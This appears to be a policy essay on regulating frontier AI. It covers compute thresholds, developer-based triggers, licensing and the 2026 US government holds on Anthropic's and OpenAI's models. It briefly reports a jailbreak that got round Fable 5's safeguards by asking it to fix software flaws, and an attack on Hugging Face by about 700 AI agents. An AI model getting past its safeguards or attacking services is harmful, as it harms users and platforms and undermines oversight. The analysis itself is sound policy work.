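The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute. The 10²⁵ threshold is therefore only one route to designation in principle, but it probably matters much more in practice, as Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, because an office with few staff needs a cutoff to decide where to look.

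The laws also differ in what they count toward their thresholds. The AI Act's recitals include activities that improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and developers use it to teach models to reason through problems.

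All of these laws rely on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand the records behind an estimate. Comparing the two methods would expose some false figures, but not a training run that a developer never mentioned.

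### What a threshold leaves unchanged

A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can probably do almost everything that a similar model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ can, and is probably no safer. The threshold only determines which model officials will examine, so it shortens the regulator's list without lowering V(D).

Any reduction in danger comes later, when developers carry out their safety duties or officials act on what they find. A threshold can change a model directly only if a developer trains a smaller one to stay below it.

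An agency that examines only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could record no harms while smaller models cause them, because it would not be monitoring those models.

### A list that keeps growing

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when hardly any other model came near that figure. By June 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, developers had trained over 30 models on that scale. If the AI Office had divided its 38 safety staff among 30 models, each model would have had little more than one person.

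Forecasts for 2026 vary widely. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to predict how many models would have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by each of three dates up to August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals ran from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", which leaves the timing largely to its judgment.

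Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would help only temporarily, because they estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

Lowering a compute threshold can cause a regulator to find fewer dangerous models if it can't examine every model on the longer list. Suppose 300 models exceed a low threshold and 15 of them have a dangerous capability, while only 30 exceed a high threshold and 12 of those have it. An office that examined 15 models at random would find, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous models on the long list but six on the short one. An office that could examine all 300 would do better with the low threshold, since it would find all 15 dangerous models instead of 12.

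Officials can, however, examine the models with the most compute first instead of choosing at random. The long list is then no worse for them than the short one, and they can go further down it when they have time. The Commission did something similar when it sent its first safety questions only to some of the most advanced developers. A low threshold then burdens developers more than officials, because developers have legal duties for all 300 models.

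### One model caught, one missed

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Including it made sense in 2024, when it was close to the frontier. By late 2026 it no longer matched the most advanced models, which is the standard the threshold is meant to approximate. Erben and colleagues judged that earlier-generation models above 10²⁵ FLOP probably pose no systemic risk.

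Meta could try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission would consider that the model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold. Both sides would spend time on a model whose weights have been public for two years. Someone who thinks the model still helps criminals might want it on the list anyway, but their reason would be that anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, which training compute does not measure.

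OpenAI's o3-mini is an example of the opposite error. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the figure passed 10²⁶ FLOP (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). They report that o3-mini matched the much larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. If so, a 10²⁶ threshold would have missed a model that was close to the frontier in the skills most relevant to cyber attacks.

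California's law would have reduced the error had it applied when o3-mini came out. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, so it would still have covered OpenAI if a larger OpenAI model qualified. But the law requires a report only with each new frontier model, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for o3-mini.

The EU's power to designate models was meant for such cases, but other definitions can limit it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model that generates proteins, even though its developer trained it with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. But the Commission would first have to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and under the guidelines such models are expected to produce language, images or video. The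 specialisation that makes a model dangerous could therefore also put it outside these rules.

### Compute after pre-training

Developers used to use nearly all of their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that later stages usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They therefore recommended leaving those stages out of the compute count. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later stages, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates of 10% to 20% for the industry.

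Counting this compute, as the EU and California do, solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 0.2 × 10²⁵ on later stages. The model might perform like one with 4 × 10²⁵ to 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, but its official count would be 10²⁵, and the EU's presumption applies only above that figure.

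A model can also use more compute when it answers a question, by generating many answers and picking the best or by reasoning for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons at length. The figures are hypothetical, but thresholds based on training compute do have this loophole. Ansari found that none of the EU's rules, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach counts compute at the time of use, and SB 53's definition does not count it either.

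Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made a broader criticism in 2024. According to Ansari, she called compute thresholds shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk that the evidence does not support. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, which seems to support part of her case. Nobody has published a reliable estimate for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether the relationship has weakened further.

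Counting compute is also difficult in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include failed runs that a developer restarts, or the training of a model that discovered a better design for its successor. Erben and colleagues consider a model made by combining ten others of 10²⁵ FLOP each. They recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶, but admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. Companies and regulators can settle such questions one at a time, but developers will keep creating new ones.

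### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They reply that critics such as Hooker misjudge the purpose of a threshold. Officials should use it to identify which models deserve a closer look, and the developer's obligations should then depend on test results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and adds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

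This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because a closer look can clear them, but it works less well for missed models, because no later test corrects a decision not to look. A first filter should therefore err towards catching too many models. Erben and colleagues nevertheless want a higher threshold, because officials can examine only so many. A shortage of capacity may therefore leave officials with a filter that misses more of the models they most need to examine.

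Defenders of compute thresholds also challenge critics to name a better measure. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but they are slow and need a finished model, and the number of users is unknown before release. The defenders' case here is strong, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of models.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model with a given capability, it has to fall, because better methods let developers reach that capability with less compute. If it is meant to catch only the most advanced models, it has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Legislators cannot say whether a threshold is out of date until they have chosen between these aims.

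The Commission could tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as training runs grow, without a new decision each time. But it would depend on developers' disclosures, so a company could influence it by choosing what to reveal. The Commission could reduce that risk by requiring developers to report the figures confidentially and publishing only the resulting threshold.

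### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should apply to companies, regardless of which models they train. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a list of companies to change far more slowly than a list of models and to be easier for generalist officials to follow. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

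A company-wide trigger also covers dangers that can't be detected from any single model's compute. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this is safer than running one big model just because each took less compute to train. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents makes that doubt more pressing. Under their rule, nobody would need to work out how much compute went into the models behind the attack to decide whether the law applied to OpenAI.

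Spending is still a proxy for risk, and using it would cause some errors. A small team with an unusually efficient method could train a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, although the chip count doesn't show the company's total research spending. A large company might spend $1 billion on AI that poses little risk. Developers could also dispute what counts as research, or have a partner pay part of the bill. A regulator would find it harder to check the accounts of a foreign company than those of a listed American one.

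California's revenue test already applies to the company, but revenue does not measure research. A new developer that had raised several billion dollars from investors but had nothing to sell could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and still not be a "large" developer, so the state could not fine it for failing to report an incident. Under the $1 billion rule, it would count from its first year of heavy spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combinations of tests, and a law that applied to any company meeting either the compute test or the spending test would catch more of these cases, but it would also lengthen the list of companies to watch.

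### Finding what the filter misses

Whatever trigger a law uses, officials can learn what it misses only by checking models or companies it doesn't cover. Random checks are the simplest method, but officials would need to run many of them. If 5% of the models below the threshold had a dangerous capability, ten random tests would find none of them about 60% of the time.

Erben and colleagues suggest an easier method, investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. They mean it as a way to catch false reports, but it would also find developers who had honestly achieved better performance with less compute, whom a regulator should also watch. The AI Office could run this comparison for every major release using published test scores, and save its own evaluators for the models that stood out.

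## Licensing and government approval before release

A compute threshold identifies which models officials should examine, but a developer may release a model before they finish examining it. Licensing prevents this by forbidding an activity, such as releasing a frontier model, until an authority permits it. Unanswered questions therefore delay a release.

### Changing the default

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who handled the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate, and each time she asked for more, the 60 days started again. The application was still pending when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe malformations in thousands of babies. In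 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide because the company had not shown it was safe, without having to discover what it did to unborn children. The main attraction of licensing for an agency with few staff is that it lets the agency stop a hazard it has not identified.

The default also affects a developer's incentive to answer regulators' questions. If a developer may release a model unless regulators object, it can delay its answers until the time to object runs out, but if it needs permission, slow answers delay its own product. When regulators are short of staff, a reporting law leaves them with unread reports about models already on sale, whereas licensing leaves models waiting for approval before they can be sold.

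A developer that has to prove a model is safe will probably run tests it would otherwise have skipped, so licensing can increase what the developer knows as well as what it tells the state. But the developer usually chooses how to run those tests and wants the model to pass. If the tests miss a hazard, the application may still look complete to the agency.

### The proposals

Anderljung and colleagues describe licences for two stages. One, for deployment, would let a company release a model widely only as long as it met a set of safety standards. They want those standards to include the developer's own risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts. The results would decide whether the company could release the model freely, with extra safeguards, or not at all.

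A development licence would apply earlier than release approval, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use some models only internally. A developer might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. American law already has similar rules. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

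Anderljung and colleagues do not choose an agency or set a deadline for licensing decisions. Under Wills's proposal for supervision, the company holds the permission, and supervisors could revoke it in extreme cases.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers of the most advanced AI systems from deploying them unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and gave it the information it requested. As introduced, the bill does not require systems to pass the tests, so testers could not block deployment because of poor results.

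### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Drug approval depends on broad agreement about what counts as evidence. A company tries a drug on a few people, then on many, and compares patients who took it with those who did not. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months of accepting them. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow almost sixfold during one ten-month review.

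Other differences between drugs and AI models are harder to fix by working faster. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change its model every week. Some users also try to defeat a model's safety features, which patients do not usually do with their medicines.

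Trials are also poorly suited to finding rare disasters. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. That may be reassuring for a drug, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people by June 2026. If one in a million of them could and would use it to cause a disaster, that would be several hundred people, and a trial with 3,000 users would almost certainly include none of them.

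Staged release transfers better. A developer could first give a model to a few companies that report problems, then release it to everyone. This helps more with faults that ordinary use reveals than with misuse, because the first customers are the least likely to attempt misuse.

### What a veto is worth

Halting a release can counter many disturbances at once, and licensing requires the agency to decide, for every model, whether to use that power. Because the decision is yes or no, the agency needs only one bit of information about each model, whether it is safe enough to release, but that bit has to summarise thousands of ways in which the model might fail.

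The table gives the average public value per submitted model on an invented scale, where a safe model is worth 10 and a refused model is worth nothing. The agency's test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 20% of safe ones.

| Hazard | Approve all | Refuse all | Follow the test | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model in 10 is dangerous and costs 100 | −1 | 0 | **5.2** | 9 |
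| 1 in 100 is dangerous and costs 100 | **8.9** | 0 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100 is dangerous and costs 10,000 | −90.1 | **0** | −12.1 | 9.9 |

Bold type marks the best result the agency can get without perfect knowledge. In the first row, vetoing every model improves the result by only 1, from −1 to 0. The test adds another 5.2, and a perfect test would add 9. Most of the value of licensing therefore comes from telling models apart, which takes specialists that agencies have trouble hiring.

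In the second row, the agency would do better to approve everything than to follow its own test, because the test blocks so many good models to stop a few bad ones. In the third row, about one in 400 of the models that pass is dangerous, which is too many when the loss from each is 10,000. The agency should refuse everything until it has a test that catches more than 92% of dangerous models. Someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible can defend giving a weak agency a veto, but has to accept that the agency will refuse nearly every model.

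In practice, officials do not know which row they are in. An agency that fears blame for a disaster will tend to refuse too much, and one that fears the industry or its allies in government will approve too much. An agency may also defer to the applicant's judgment. Since applicants think their own models are safe, this has the same result as approving everything, but the public wrongly believes that the models have been checked.

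In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible, and cautioned against rushing into them. The figures above support that caution for licensing, which requires officials to decide whether to approve each model. A disclosure law, by contrast, still has some value if officials understand only part of what they read.

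### Eighteen days without Fable

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in 2026 its government decided several times whether a company could offer a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Export controls were poorly suited to this, because Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply with an order that applied only to foreign nationals.

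By Anthropic's account, the evidence was thin. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific reasons, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

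If this is right, the order was hard to justify. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could do without it. But Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government thought the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of the more restricted Mythos. Gold also reports that the warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that sells its own AI models. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the government has not published its evidence.

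Government testers contributed more before and after the order than to the decision itself. US officials and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, in a programme that took thousands of hours, including the work of Anthropic's staff and private testers. Transformer reports that CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the order, but that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

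On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required their approval. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to his letter as described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

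Gold reports that Anthropic worked with the government to address undisclosed risks before the partial release of Mythos. The models may have become safer in those 18 days, but the public does not know what changed. The episode is also consistent with a weak agency blocking a model it did not understand and backing down when more powerful officials objected.

Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had just lost access to its best products, so it had an obvious interest in asking for such a process. Still, a written standard would have let outsiders judge whether the jailbreak met it.

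### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to release the model to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The report's unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

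The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government had approved each company and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. OpenAI judged that the model fell short of the "critical" level in its safety policy and was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

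Testing staff had a clearer role than in Anthropic's case. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions as they came up, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The company had permission by 7 July and released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

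Transformer, however, describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agency can run the tests while others decide how much the results count. The tests came before the approval, but that does not show that a bad result would have prevented it.

Both companies got approval quickly by the standards of medicines regulation. CAISI can evidently do useful work in two weeks, at least if the developer makes its engineers available. However, the delays affected only two companies, and senior officials took a personal interest in each. They could not give that much attention to every new model.

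### A voluntary review with a secret standard

By then the White House was building a more regular process. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), answers the main questions about who decides and when:

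- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, determines which models the framework covers, after consulting other officials.
- The evidence comes from a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities.
- Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. They also work with officials to choose those partners.

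The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Formally, release is still allowed by default, and a developer that hears nothing after 30 days may go ahead. Mondaq reports that an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. It also suggests that taking part may prove close to compulsory, because refusing would invite national security scrutiny. OpenAI's experience supports this view, since it restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a legal order.

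The politics of the order resembled those of the decisions on particular models. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other figures in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Officials finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. It was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review or whether one had taken place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Sam Altman called the process "productive".

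As with AISI's methods, there are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but those reasons do not apply to the level of danger that leads to a refusal, the deadline, or the number of models reviewed. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's answer depends on the model's danger or the company's connections. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

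### Large firms and small ones

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. An application costs much the same for a small developer as for a large one, and a large developer can employ staff solely to handle applications. Licensed companies also have an interest in strict standards that they can meet. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can entrench incumbents, and propose subsidies and support to limit the cost for smaller organisations.

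A deployment licence that covers only the most capable models probably costs little compared with training them, so a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an application. The burden becomes serious if the law's threshold stays fixed while cheaper methods and chips bring more developers above it.

Informal approval may entrench large firms more than a statute would. OpenAI could discuss its model with the commerce secretary and send experts to Washington at short notice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies not invited to the August briefing might struggle to decide whether to join a framework they had not seen.

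About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before their competitors did, an advantage that depended partly on the government. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Publishing the criteria for early access and keeping the preview short would each address much of this objection.

### Models in use before release

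A deployment licence does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. One of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so requiring a licence for release would have made no difference. The requirement could even make the problem worse, because while an application waits, the developer can still use the model for its own research, and outsiders know less about it than they would after a release.

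A development licence could cover the period before release. Officials could check the developer's containment and security precautions before training, when there is no finished model to test. Wills's supervisors could also find out about models that a company uses but has not announced. Either approach takes more staff than reviewing releases, because training and internal use go on all year.

### Foreign and open-weight models

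A government can refuse a licence only to companies under its jurisdiction. The United States can delay GPT-5.6, but once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, Americans can download them without their government's approval. If refusals make American models scarcer, some customers will turn to foreign ones that nobody has reviewed.

The objection is strongest when a comparable model is already available, as Anthropic said of Fable's ability to find those software flaws. If foreign models are several months behind, a refusal still leaves time to repair software or improve safeguards, though it does not permanently stop the capability from spreading.

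Open weights also make a mistakenly granted licence impossible to fully reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. The same mistake might cause a few weeks of harm if the model ran on the developer's own computers. An agency should therefore want stronger evidence before it approves open weights, even if the model's capabilities are the same. The stricter standard would most affect researchers and small companies, who depend most on downloadable models.

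### Queues

When applications arrive irregularly, an agency that is busy most of the time builds up a surprisingly long queue. In the simplest model from queueing theory, which assumes that both the gaps between applications and the length of reviews vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the time that the agency is busy. Suppose a review takes 20 days and a new application arrives every 25 days on average, or about 15 a year. The agency is then busy 80% of the time, and an application waits 80 days before anyone looks at it. If more staff could cut the review to 10 days, the wait would fall to under a week.

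Extra staff are worth much more under licensing than their effect on a single review suggests. Developers may also be willing to pay for them through fees, since each week of delay costs a developer sales. Fees make the agency depend on its applicants for income, although a levy that does not vary with the agency's decisions would weaken that dependence.

A legal deadline would protect developers from an agency that never decides. But if applications are approved automatically when time runs out, developers benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly. The law could stop the clock while the agency waits for information, as Kelsey's requests did in effect. It could also allow a limited release to approved partners when the deadline passes, with no wider release until officials decide.
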